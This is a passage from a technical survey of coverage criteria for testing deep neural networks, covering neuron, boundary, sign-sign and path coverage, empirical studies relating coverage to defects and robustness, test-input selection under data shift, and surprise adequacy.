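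The test images come from the same source as the training data, so, as expected, they mostly stay within the training range in the two larger networks. The boundary score is also low because ReLU never outputs less than 0. If a neuron's activation was 0 for even one training image, no test can push it below its training range. The percentages imply that the tests pushed 40 of LeNet-5's 268 neurons above their training range and only 6 below it. If most neurons in a network have a training minimum of 0, its boundary coverage cannot go much above 50%.

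### An example with four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each had activations between 0 and 1 on the training data. The test set has two inputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Input B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

- **Neuron coverage at threshold 0.5 is 3/4.** Input A activates neuron 1 above the threshold, and input B activates neurons 2 and 3.
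- **4-section coverage is 6/16.** The sections are 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. The inputs reach two sections each for neurons 1 and 2. They reach one for neuron 3, because 1.2 is outside the range, and one for neuron 4, because both of its activations are 0.
- **Neuron boundary coverage is 1/8.** Each neuron has an upper and a lower corner, and the only activation outside the training range is the 1.2.
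- **Strong neuron activation coverage is 1/4**, for the same reason.
- **Top-1 neuron coverage is 2/4.** Neuron 1 is the most active for input A, and neuron 3 for input B.

These figures use unscaled activations. With DeepXplore's scaling, neuron coverage drops to 2/4. Dividing input B's activations by their maximum, 1.2, reduces neuron 2's activation from 0.6 to 0.5, which no longer exceeds the threshold. Neuron 2 no longer counts as covered because neuron 3 was unusually active, even though neuron 2's raw activation hasn't changed.

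### Testing the effect of one neuron on the next

All of these criteria look at neurons one at a time or rank them within a layer. They don't measure whether a neuron has any effect on the rest of the network. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, address this by adapting modified condition/decision coverage, a strict criterion that engineers use for the most critical avionics software. Consider this decision in a program:

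(*a* > 3 or *b* = 0) and *c* ≠ 4

It has three conditions, and the tests must show that each can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

| Test | *a* > 3 | *b* = 0 | *c* ≠ 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the condition on *a*, and the outcome changes. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for *b*, and tests 1 and 4 for *c*.

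In a network, Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. The targets are pairs of connected neurons in adjacent layers, and it takes two inputs to cover a pair. A neuron changes sign between two inputs if its weighted sum, before ReLU, is negative for one input and zero or positive for the other. It changes value if the difference is large by some measure that the tester chooses. This gives four criteria:

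| Criterion | Neuron in the earlier layer | Neuron in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Changes sign, and no other neuron in its layer does | Changes sign |
| Value-sign | Changes value, and no neuron in its layer changes sign | Changes sign |
| Sign-value | Changes sign, and no other neuron in its layer does | Changes value but not sign |
| Value-value | Changes value, and no neuron in its layer changes sign | Changes value but not sign |

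The definitions also work for groups of neurons, such as feature maps.

Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the same work, prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers only if the sign of the neuron in the later layer differs between them, so one of the inputs must activate that neuron. The reverse is not true, since a test set can activate every neuron without isolating the effect of any single neuron.

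But sign-sign coverage doesn't fully isolate that effect either, as an example in both versions shows using the toy network from the survey by Huang and colleagues. The sums in the first hidden layer are 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for the input (0.1, 0), and −1, 2 and −1 for (0, −1). Only the first neuron changes sign, because zero counts as positive. The first neuron's sum in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14, so the pair formed by the first neurons of the two layers counts as covered, even though the second neuron's sum in the first hidden layer also changed.

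However, the first neuron contributes little to the change from 0.8 to −14. Its weight to the next neuron is 2, so switching it off removes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and leaves a sum of 0, which still counts as positive. The other 14 comes from the second neuron, whose activation rises from 0 to 2 and whose weight is −7. The criterion attributes the effect to the wrong neuron because it holds only the signs of the other neurons fixed, not their values. This problem can't arise in a program, where a condition is either true or false.

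Ordinary images rarely meet the sign-sign conditions, because two different pictures usually change the signs of many neurons at once. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured most of the criteria in this section with one tool. On the standard MNIST test set, sign-sign coverage of feature maps was 5.8% for LeNet-1, 44.2% for LeNet-4 and 10.6% for LeNet-5.

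Sun and colleagues therefore compute inputs that meet the conditions. If the on/off pattern of the ReLUs is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find the suitable image closest to a given one. This method reached sign-sign coverage of 86.7% to 100% on ten small, fully connected MNIST networks. For larger networks they use a gradient search, which is faster but may fail to find a suitable input even when one exists.

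Sign-sign coverage takes a lot of computation. A set of 10,000 tests has almost 50 million pairs, and the work also grows with the square of the number of neurons. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) left it out of *Antidote or Placebo?*, their study of coverage on language models, for this reason.

### Paths through several layers

Path coverage extends the idea to longer chains. Guo and colleagues describe DeepPath, in which a path consists of one neuron from each of several consecutive layers. Each neuron is either active or inactive, and in the strictest version the tests must produce every combination along every path. Three layers of 100 neurons have a million paths with eight combinations each, or eight million targets. One image produces one combination on each path, so it covers exactly an eighth of the targets. Many of the rest may be impossible to reach. Each additional layer of 100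 neurons multiplies the number of targets by 200.

In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) track only the neurons that matter for the network's answer. Their criterion, neuron path coverage, finds these neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the predicted class and works backwards, dividing that score among the neurons of each layer according to their contribution. The neurons that contribute most in each layer form the image's critical decision path. Xie and colleagues group the training images of each class by the similarity of their paths and merge the paths in each group into one typical path.

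One path-based coverage criterion compares the path formed by a new image's critical neurons with each typical path of the predicted class. In each layer, the overlap is the number of neurons in both paths divided by the number in either. The criterion splits the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and coverage is the share of intervals that the tests reach across all classes, groups and layers. A second version uses the distance between activations along the path instead of the overlap.

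There is good evidence that these paths affect the network's predictions. In a CIFAR-10 network, the critical paths contained on average 17.9% of the neurons in each layer. Setting these neurons to zero changed the predicted class of every training image, while setting all the other neurons to zero changed it for only 0.1%. The counting is more arbitrary, because Xie and colleagues divide the overlap into 200 intervals. Overlaps of 40.2% and 40.7% therefore count as different behaviour, and there is no obvious reason why a test set should contain both.

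### Problems with counting

Every criterion here turns continuous activations into a list of targets, and somebody has to choose where to draw the lines. Usman and colleagues show how much this choice matters for neuron coverage. They measured it on the standard test sets, with ResNet20 (a 20-layer relative of ResNet18) trained on CIFAR-10 and the other networks on MNIST:

| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
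|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 76.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 63.8% | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 59.4% | 67.1% | 14.0% |

ResNet20 seems to be the most thoroughly tested of the four networks at a threshold of 0.5 but the least at 0.75, even though the network and its test set are the same. The definition of neuron coverage gives no basis for choosing between thresholds. Scores from different studies are hard to compare even at the same threshold. On the same test images at 0.75, Pei and colleagues report 57.7% for their LeNet-1, while Usman and colleagues report 23.8% for theirs.

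The other criteria also depend on chosen settings. Usman and colleagues report that LeNet-1's k-multisection coverage is 95.0% with 10 sections per neuron and 60.2% with 1,000. The criteria based on changes in value need a threshold for how large a change counts. Sun and colleagues required the next neuron's sum to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage, and they admit that these choices are experimental.

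Coarse criteria also reach their maximum too early. For LeNet-5, neuron coverage and top-k coverage did so after a tenth of the test set, so a tester using them would have no reason to run the other 9,000 images. In another experiment, Usman and colleagues made test sets of 800 MNIST images, each set containing one to ten different digits. At a threshold of 0, neuron coverage was 100% even when every image showed the same digit, so a tester relying on this score would have stopped without trying the other nine. Sign-sign coverage stayed at 0% even with all ten digits. Most of the other criteria were highest for the set with all ten.

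Finer targets delay saturation, but the score then partly reflects the size of the test set. If a neuron has 10,000 sections and 10,000 images land in them evenly at random, some sections will get several images and others none, so the images will reach only about 63% of the sections on average. The MNIST test set's 37% to 40% at this setting is therefore partly a result of having only 10,000 images. With top-k patterns, nearly every image can have its own pattern, which makes counting patterns almost the same as counting images. Ma and colleagues found 9,684 different top-3 patterns among the 10,000 MNIST test images for LeNet-5, and 4,999 different top-1 patterns among 5,000 ImageNet images for each of two larger networks.

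The most basic problem with counting single neurons is that it ignores combinations. Pei and colleagues defend neuron coverage by citing research in which each neuron tends to detect its own feature, independently of the others. But in their own example, the network misclassifies a red-nosed clown because the neurons for "nose" and "red" are active together. An ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a red car activates the "red" neuron, so these two pictures already cover both. Adding the clown would not increase neuron coverage, although it is the only one of the three pictures that the network gets wrong.

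Criteria that use training ranges or rankings can still miss new combinations of activations. In the four-neuron example, a third input, C, with activations (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0) is the first to activate neurons 1 and 2 strongly at the same time, but it doesn't change any of the scores. Neuron coverage, 4-section coverage and both corner-case scores stay the same because A or B has already produced each of these values in the same neuron. Top-1 coverage stays the same because neuron 1, the most active for C, was already the most active for A.

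Some criteria, such as DeepCT, count combinations of neuron states. DeepCT takes groups of neurons in the same layer and counts the on/off combinations that the tests produce. A layer of 100 neurons has 19,800 possible combinations for pairs and about 1.3 million for groups of three. But DeepCT records only whether each neuron is on or off, so a weak activation counts the same as a strong one.

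## Whether higher neuron coverage means better tests

Anyone who treats coverage as a target assumes that a test set with higher coverage is a better test set. Since 2019, researchers have checked this by generating tests with extra coverage, comparing networks, retraining networks on tests that add coverage, and drawing random test sets from ordinary images. Depending on the experiment, "better" can mean that the tests expose more errors, that they expose more kinds of error, or that retraining on them makes a network more robust.

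### Pushing coverage up on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, changed two standard attacks, CW and PGD, so that they also try to raise neuron coverage. For an image *x* with label *y*, the modified CW attack looks for the change *δ* that minimises:

*α* · *L*(*h*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) + ‖*δ*‖ + *λ* · Σ<sub>*l*</sub> KL(out<sub>*l*</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *U*)

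The first two terms make up the ordinary attack. *L* is low when the network *h* gives a wrong label, and ‖*δ*‖ is the largest change to any pixel. The last term, which is new, compares the activations in each layer *l* with a uniform distribution *U*, in which all neurons are equally active. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if the activations are equal and grows as a few neurons dominate. If one neuron in a layer of four accounts for 70% of the total activation and the others for 10% each, the divergence is 0.45. Lowering this term should activate inactive neurons, and the weight *λ*, which ranged from 0 to 100,000, sets how much the term counts in the attack.

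Each test set started as 100 images with every class equally represented. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered these images under many combinations of network, attack, *λ* and target layer, which gave 2,095 test sets. Four of the eight networks read MNIST digits, two classify CIFAR-10 images and two predict a car's steering angle. At a threshold of 0.2, the original images covered 23% of the neurons on average, and the new term raised this figure by about a sixth. But on one steering network, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by an average of 16%.

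They then measured three properties of every test set. One was defects found, measured as the share of altered images that the network got wrong. For the steering networks, they divided the range of angles into 25 two-degree intervals and counted an answer in the wrong interval as an error.

They measured naturalness with two scores from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high when a classifier trained on ImageNet confidently gives each image one label and the set as a whole gets many different labels. The Fréchet Inception Distance is the distance between two Gaussian distributions, one fitted to such a network's features for the original images and the other to its features for the altered images. A lower distance means more natural images. Neither score suits handwritten digits, so the naturalness results cover only CIFAR-10 and driving.

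The last property is how evenly the network's answers spread over the classes. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of images that the network assigns to class *k*, and there are |*C*| classes, then:

evenness = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* log *p<sub>k</sub>* / log |*C*|

Ecologists use this formula to measure the balance of species in a habitat. It gives 1 if every class is equally common and 0 if every image gets the same label.

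For each property there are 64 correlations with neuron coverage, one for each combination of network, attack and coverage threshold (naturalness has half as many networks but two scores). Harel-Canada and colleagues call a correlation strong if it is at least 0.7. In this table, "positive" always means that more coverage went with a better test set:

| Property | Strongly positive | All positive | Negative | No value |
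|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 | 23 | 33 | 8 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 20 | 44 | 0 |
| Evenness | 3 | 39 | 21 | 4 |

These results rule out a dependable benefit from raising coverage. They are weaker evidence that raising it does harm, because the counts include correlations close to zero. For defects, the average correlation over the networks ranges from −0.38 to 0.10, depending on the attack and the threshold, and is within 0.1 of zero in seven of the eight cases. The sign can also depend on the threshold. Both strong positive correlations for defects come from one fully connected MNIST network under the CW attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, but at a threshold of 0 the correlation for that network and attack is −0.67.

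The evidence against coverage is clearest for naturalness, although more than half of the PGD results there are not statistically significant. Harel-Canada and colleagues also conclude that higher coverage makes a network's answers more lopsided, but most of the evenness correlations in the table are positive, and all eight averages are above zero. This may be partly because evenness is linked to attack success. The images start out balanced, so a failed attack leaves them balanced. In the MNIST network just mentioned, the evenness correlations at thresholds of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 are 0.77, −0.70 and −0.76, close to the defect correlations with the signs reversed.

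### Why aiming at coverage can backfire

Adding the coverage term made the attacks succeed less often. They succeeded on 65% of images on average without it, on 53% with *λ* at 1, and on 35% with *λ* at 100,000. Any unrelated second aim might have had a similar effect, and the experiment had no control for this, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to coverage in particular. But a tester who generates tests this way gets fewer successful attacks whatever the cause. The result fits the trial runs of DeepXplore, in which the coverage term led to fewer disagreements.

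Equal activity is also an odd goal, because ordinary images activate some neurons strongly and others hardly at all. An image that activates all of them about equally is likely to look strange. Harel-Canada and colleagues show two test sets with coverage of 29% and 33%. Both contain visibly distorted images, but the set with higher coverage is much noisier, and its Fréchet distance from the originals is about 29 times as large.

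Coverage can also rise because the altered images drift towards one class. Some digits activate more neurons than others. Averaged over ten thresholds, images of 8 had the highest coverage and images of 6 the lowest. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to raise coverage, which went up by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images as 8, up from 10%. This is better evidence of skewed predictions than the correlations are, because it shows how the skew arises, but it comes from one network and one test set.

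Full neuron coverage is a poor goal because it ignores combinations of features. If one neuron detected vehicles and another detected stop signs, a single picture with both would cover both neurons, and a tester aiming only for coverage would have no reason to try a stop sign on an empty road. Many neurons also don't detect one clear feature. Harel-Canada and colleagues point to a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

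A different way of raising coverage might avoid these problems, so they also analysed tests from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a similar tool for driving networks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with evenness in DeepTest's tests, but with none of the three properties in DeepXplore's. Many of the driving scenes from these tools were completely white but kept their original steering angles as the correct answers, so a network's failure on them does not reveal a defect.

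### Coverage and robustness

A network's robustness is how much an image must change before the network's answer changes. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared robustness with eight coverage criteria on 100 networks, using more than 6,100 GPU hours. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each one with FGSM, CW and JSMA (which makes large changes to a few influential pixels), and retrained it separately on the adversarial images from each attack, which produced the other 75 networks.

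Exact robustness is infeasible to compute for networks of this size, so they used two stand-ins. The CLEVER score estimates how far an image can be changed in any direction without altering its label, so higher is better. The Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so lower is better.

Dong and colleagues report Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks. It is 1 if the network with higher coverage is always more robust, and −1 if it never is. The correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score ranged from −0.29 to −0.16. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage is less robust in about 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. Strong neuron activation coverage was the only criterion that correlated positively with robustness, and the correlation was weak and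 limited to CIFAR-10.

This part of the study provides little evidence about test sets, because it varied the networks and used the same test images for every network performing the same task. It is relevant, though, to Usman and colleagues' suggestion that developers could choose between networks for the same task by favouring the one with high coverage on most criteria. Judging by Dong and colleagues' evidence, this would be useless at best for finding the more robust network.

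In their other analysis, which is closer to the question of test quality, they added the adversarial inputs to the test set and compared the rise in each coverage score with the change in robustness after retraining. No criterion showed a positive correlation. The only significant correlation was negative, between top-k neuron coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

Dong and colleagues suggest that repairing a network differs from repairing software. A programmer who finds a bug can correct only the faulty line, whereas retraining may change all of a network's weights, and the result can behave quite differently from the original. If so, retraining on a test set that is good at revealing errors might not improve robustness. They also warn that some correlations in the GoogLeNet family were the opposite of those in the LeNet and VGG families, so figures that pool all the networks may hide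 real differences between designs.

### Retraining on tests that add coverage

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, built a series of training sets with rising coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

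1. Split the training images into several parts.
2. Transform the images in one part at random, for example by rotating or blurring them, with a tool called DeepHunter.
3. Keep the transformed images that the network gets wrong and that reach new coverage targets, and add them to the training set.
4. Do the same with the next part, so that each training set contains the previous one and has higher coverage.
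5. Retrain the original network on each training set and compare the results.

Most of the quality measures concern adversarial inputs, such as the share that the network gets wrong, its confidence in the wrong answers, and the size of the changes that caused the errors. Yan and colleagues found that none of these measures improved steadily as coverage rose, and so did Yang and colleagues. But even a steady improvement would have been weak evidence that coverage helps, because the training sets also grew at each step, and more training images may help whether or not they add coverage.

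For a better comparison, Yang and colleagues retrained one group of networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and another on misclassified images that did not. If coverage matters, the first group should do better. They found no significant difference on any of eleven quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. But they do not give the size of the differences, so they could have missed a modest advantage.

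They also compared DeepHunter with gradient attacks on four image datasets. FGSM and PGD produced test sets with significantly higher error rates than DeepHunter did (p < 0.001). This is expected, because a gradient attack searches directly for a change that causes an error, while DeepHunter makes random changes.

The case for coverage-guided tests is stronger when the goal is to repair a network. After retraining on gradient attacks, networks were significantly less accurate on DeepHunter's images than before (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the errors from gradient attacks either. A team that tests only with gradient attacks would therefore miss a set of real weaknesses. Retraining with either kind of test also significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002).

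Yan and colleagues attributed this to DeepHunter's ability to rotate and blur images, which gradient attacks can't do. To check, Yang and colleagues made one version of the tool that only changes contrast, brightness and pixel values, and another that only moves, scales, shears, rotates or blurs the image. Retraining on gradient attacks worked no better against the first version than against the second. So DeepHunter and gradient attacks seem to find different errors even when both alter pixel values.

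It isn't clear that coverage guidance explains why DeepHunter finds errors that gradient attacks miss. Its random transformations would produce unusual images without any coverage score, and the images that added no coverage were about as useful for retraining as those that did. A fair test would be to run the same transformations without coverage guidance and check whether they still find such errors.

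The finding weakens the case against coverage in one respect. If training on rotated and blurred images gives no protection against gradient attacks, quality measures based on adversarial inputs may miss the improvements from such training. A network could become much better at recognizing rotated digits without any change in these scores.

### Counting kinds of error in ordinary images

All of these experiments depend on artificial images and count every misclassified image as a separate defect, although a network that confuses sloppy 4s with 9s may get fifty test images wrong for the same reason. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, avoid both problems by using ordinary test images, grouping the misclassified ones by their content and the kind of mistake, and counting each group as one fault.

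To check whether the groups were meaningful, they retrained a network on 85% of the images in one group, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other groups. They did this for the ten largest groups in each of two CIFAR-10 networks. The retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images from the same group, and 28% and 30% of the images from other groups. The groups overlap somewhat, but images in the same group seem to share a cause.

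They then drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and correlated the number of faults in each test set with its coverage. Fixing the size matters because larger test sets tend to have both more coverage and more errors.

For comparison they included geometric diversity, which ignores the tested network entirely. A separate network, already trained on ImageNet, turns each image into a list of features. If *V* is the matrix with one row of features per image, the score is:

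geometric diversity = det(*V* · *V*<sup>T</sup>)

This determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two rows of length 1, it is 1 if they are at right angles, 0.75 if the angle between them is 60 degrees, and 0 if they are identical, so near-duplicate rows bring it close to 0.

The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations with the number of faults across the five sizes. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

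| Data and network | Neuron coverage | Top-k neuron coverage | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | −0.22 to 0.22 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | −0.06 to 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | −0.07 to 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | −0.06 to 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.22 | 0.26 to 0.32 |

Aghababaeyan and colleagues' conclusion that coverage and faults are not correlated is a little too strong, because their results fit a weak positive relationship at least as well as none. With 60 test sets, a rank correlation below about 0.25 can't reach statistical significance, so the experiment could easily miss a weak relationship. The 20 correlations for neuron coverage behind this table average 0.09, with 16 positive and two significant. The average for top-k neuron coverage is 0.17.

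Geometric diversity does better, with an average correlation of 0.31, and it needs no access to the tested network. But the diversity ranking still accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the fault ranking, so a tester who picked the most diverse of several random test sets would often miss the one with the most faults.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which neuron coverage rose with the number of misclassified images when the test sets included adversarial inputs, but not when they contained only natural ones. Validating a criterion on adversarial inputs can therefore make it look much better at finding errors than it is on the images a system normally receives.

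### Choosing tests when the data change

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 ways to choose which inputs from an unlabelled pool to label, on ordinary and shifted data. They had each method pick 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs and counted how many the network got wrong. The following table gives the average count over the four sizes, so each number is out of 125. The shifted pools are half ordinary and half changed inputs, except under label shift, where only the mix of digits or steering angles differs. For steering, the count is also averaged over eleven tolerances from 0 to 25 degrees.

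| Pool | Random choice | Neuron coverage | Uncertainty | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (LeNet-5), ordinary | 1.0 | 2.0 | 51.3 | 59.8 |
| Digits, corrupted | 14.3 | 6.8 | 76.8 | 115.0 |
| Digits, other handwriting | 9.5 | 13.0 | 69.0 | 119.8 |
| Digits, adversarial | 61.3 | 1.8 | 118.3 | 125.0 |
| Digits, label shift | 1.8 | 1.0 | 46.8 | 55.3 |
| Steering, ordinary | 27.3 | 57.7 | – | – |
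| Steering, corrupted | 31.5 | 69.0 | – | – |
| Steering, other road images | 28.3 | 61.2 | – | – |
| Steering, adversarial | 56.4 | 122.0 | – | – |
| Steering, label shift | 47.6 | 61.5 | – | – |

The uncertainty method, DeepGini, prioritizes images for which the network spreads its probability over several labels. The surprise method, distance-based surprise adequacy, prioritizes images whose activation traces are unusual for the class that the network predicts. Both methods need classes, so they don't apply to networks that predict steering angles.

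For classification, choosing test inputs by neuron coverage finds fewer errors than choosing them at random. Across all 22 classification settings, which include film reviews and Android apps as well as digits, neuron coverage found about 9 errors per 125 inputs, random choice about 16, and the surprise method 105. Neuron coverage also found the fewest groups of similar errors, about 2.2, compared with 2.7 for random choice and 10.2 for the surprise method.

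In the most striking case, LeNet-5 misclassifies about half of the adversarial digits in the pool, but the images selected by neuron coverage contained fewer than two errors on average. One possible reason is that images which strongly activate many neurons are often clear examples that are easy for the network to classify.

On the steering task, neuron coverage was the best method overall. It found an average of 66 errors per 125 images, against 38 for random choice, and 11.9 groups of similar errors, against 7.5. It beat random choice in seven of the eight settings. This is the strongest result in favour of neuron coverage in any of these studies, and it held up under every kind of shift that Zhang and colleagues tried. But all eight settings involve the same task, so the result may be specific to steering networks.

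Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods is largely stable from one kind of shift to another, so a tester need not know in advance how the data will change. This clearly holds for the surprise method, which found the most misclassified inputs in almost every classification setting. Neuron coverage is less predictable. In a pool that was half adversarial Android apps, it found 66 errors per 125 inputs, compared with 11 for random choice, but on adversarial digits it did worse than random choice.

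A method that is good at finding errors is usually bad at estimating accuracy, because it selects an unrepresentative sample. For classification, accuracy estimates from inputs selected by the surprise method were off by an average of 73 percentage points, compared with 2 points for random selection. For steering, neuron coverage gave the worst estimates. Testers who want both to find errors and to get a reliable accuracy estimate need two samples.

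Coverage did better at selecting inputs for retraining. For classification, k-multisection neuron coverage improved accuracy the most, by an average of 4.37 percentage points. But the next two methods were close behind, at 4.31 and 4.15 points, and k-multisection coverage was by far the slowest of the 15 methods. It took about an hour on average to choose 200 inputs from every pool in a dataset, while PACE, the method with the 4.15-point improvement, took 39 seconds.

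### The comparison with code coverage

Code coverage has a similar record in ordinary software. Harel-Canada and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both cite *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). Engineers still use code coverage, and one could argue that a weak correlation is no reason to give up neuron coverage either.

The argument works only if neuron coverage is useful in the same way as code coverage. A programmer can read a line of code that no test runs and write a test for it, but nobody can tell from an inactive neuron what kind of image is missing from the tests. Neuron coverage therefore depends more than code coverage on evidence that higher coverage is associated with finding errors, and that evidence is weak outside the use of coverage to guide test generation.

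The question matters in practice because coverage scores may become formal requirements. Usman and colleagues expect criteria that resemble established software measures to be more likely than others to enter certification procedures for safety-critical systems with neural networks. A required minimum would give developers a reason to raise the score in the easiest way available. The experiment with the digit 8 shows that a generator can raise it by turning other digits into 8s.

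## Scoring an input by its distance from the training data

The counting criteria apply to whole test sets and are of little use for comparing two inputs. A single image puts each neuron in one section of its training range, so its k-multisection coverage is 1/*k* whatever the image shows, or slightly less if some activations fall outside the range. An activation far outside the range also counts no more than one just outside it. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, made these objections and proposed a score for each input, based on how far its activation trace lies from those of the training data. For a classifier, the procedure is:

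1. Run the training set through the network and record the activation trace of every image, usually for one layer.
2. Group the traces by the class that the network predicts.
3. Run the new input, and record its trace and predicted class.
4. Compare its trace with the training traces in that class.

The comparison stays within one class because an image can be unusual for a 7 even if its trace would be ordinary for another digit.

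### Surprise as low likelihood

The likelihood version estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new trace:

*f*(*x*) = (1 / |*T<sub>c</sub>*|) · Σ<sub>*x<sub>i</sub>* ∈ *T<sub>c</sub>*</sub> *K*(*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x<sub>i</sub>*))

likelihood-based surprise = −log *f*(*x*)

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation trace of input *x*, and *T<sub>c</sub>* is the set of training images that the network assigns to the predicted class *c*. *K* is a bell-shaped function that is highest when the two traces are the same. The method, kernel density estimation, adds up the values of *K* between the new trace and the trace of each image in *T<sub>c</sub>*. A setting called the bandwidth determines how wide *K* is.

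A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. Surprise can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

The estimate becomes unworkable with too many neurons, so Kim and colleagues use a single layer and drop neurons whose activations hardly vary over the training set. This version also works for tasks without classes, such as predicting a steering angle, if it compares the new trace with all the training traces.

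### Surprise as distance

The distance version needs classes. It finds the training trace of the predicted class that is nearest to the new trace, then divides two distances:

distance-based surprise = (distance from the new trace to that training trace) / (distance from that training trace to the nearest one of another class)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that every trace is a point on a plane. The training traces are (1, 1) and (4, 1) for class A, and (8, 1) and (8, 4) for class B. The network assigns all five of these new inputs to class A:

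| Input | Trace | Nearest class A trace | Distance to it | Its distance to class B | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 2) | (4, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Q | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| R | (4, 4) | (4, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| S | (7, 1) | (4, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| T | (4, 13) | (4, 1) | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

Q and R are equally far from their nearest class A training traces, but R scores higher because its nearest trace is closer to class B. The formula ignores direction, however, so R and S both score 0.75. R is not close to any trace, while S is almost on top of a class B trace, which suggests that the network has mislabelled S.

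The score also depends heavily on individual training images. If the training set contained one odd image with the trace (4, 12), which the network also assigned to class A, T's surprise would drop from 3.00 to 0.11. The likelihood version is less affected, since one stray trace adds little density.

Despite these weaknesses, the distance version is the surprise method that did so well in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

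### From surprise to coverage

To score a whole test set, Kim and colleagues divide the range from 0 to an upper bound *U* into *n* equal buckets:

surprise coverage = (number of buckets that contain at least one test's surprise) / *n*

The bound *U* is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum, but its value affects the coverage score. With *U* = 1 and four buckets, P, Q, R and S reach three buckets and T falls outside the range, so coverage is 75%. With *U* = 4 and four buckets, P, Q, R and S fall in the first bucket and T in the third, so the same five inputs give 50% coverage.

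Kim and colleagues chose the bounds by hand. For the likelihood version, they used 2,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 buckets in both cases. A surprise coverage of 60% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bound and the number of buckets.

Each input falls in at most one bucket, so a test set needs at least 1,000 inputs to fill 1,000 buckets. The buckets also group inputs by how surprising they are, not by why. R and S are unusual for different reasons, but adding S to a test set that already contains R does not raise its coverage.

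Surprise coverage responds more to unusual inputs than neuron coverage does. When Kim and colleagues added 5,000 adversarial images to the MNIST test set, distance-based surprise coverage rose from 46.0% to 72.3%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. They did not compare these increases with those from adding new clean images.

### Surprising but still relevant

Kim and colleagues argue that a good test should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". Familiar inputs rarely expose errors, but errors on very unfamiliar inputs can be unimportant. For example, misclassifying a picture of a traffic sign would not be much of a defect in a network that classifies animals. They therefore recommend a test set that covers the whole range of surprise up to the bound.

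To see whether this helps with retraining, they drew 100 adversarial images at random from the lowest quarter of the range, the lower half, the lowest three quarters, or the full range. They trained the network on these images for five more rounds, repeated this 20 times, and measured accuracy on all the adversarial images. The same three researchers later repeated the experiment with newly trained networks in a longer journal study, *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023). The table shows accuracy on FGSM images of MNIST digits, using distance-based surprise:

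| Images used for retraining | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| Lowest quarter of the range | 15.6% | 24.6% |
| Lower half | 19.7% | 28.0% |
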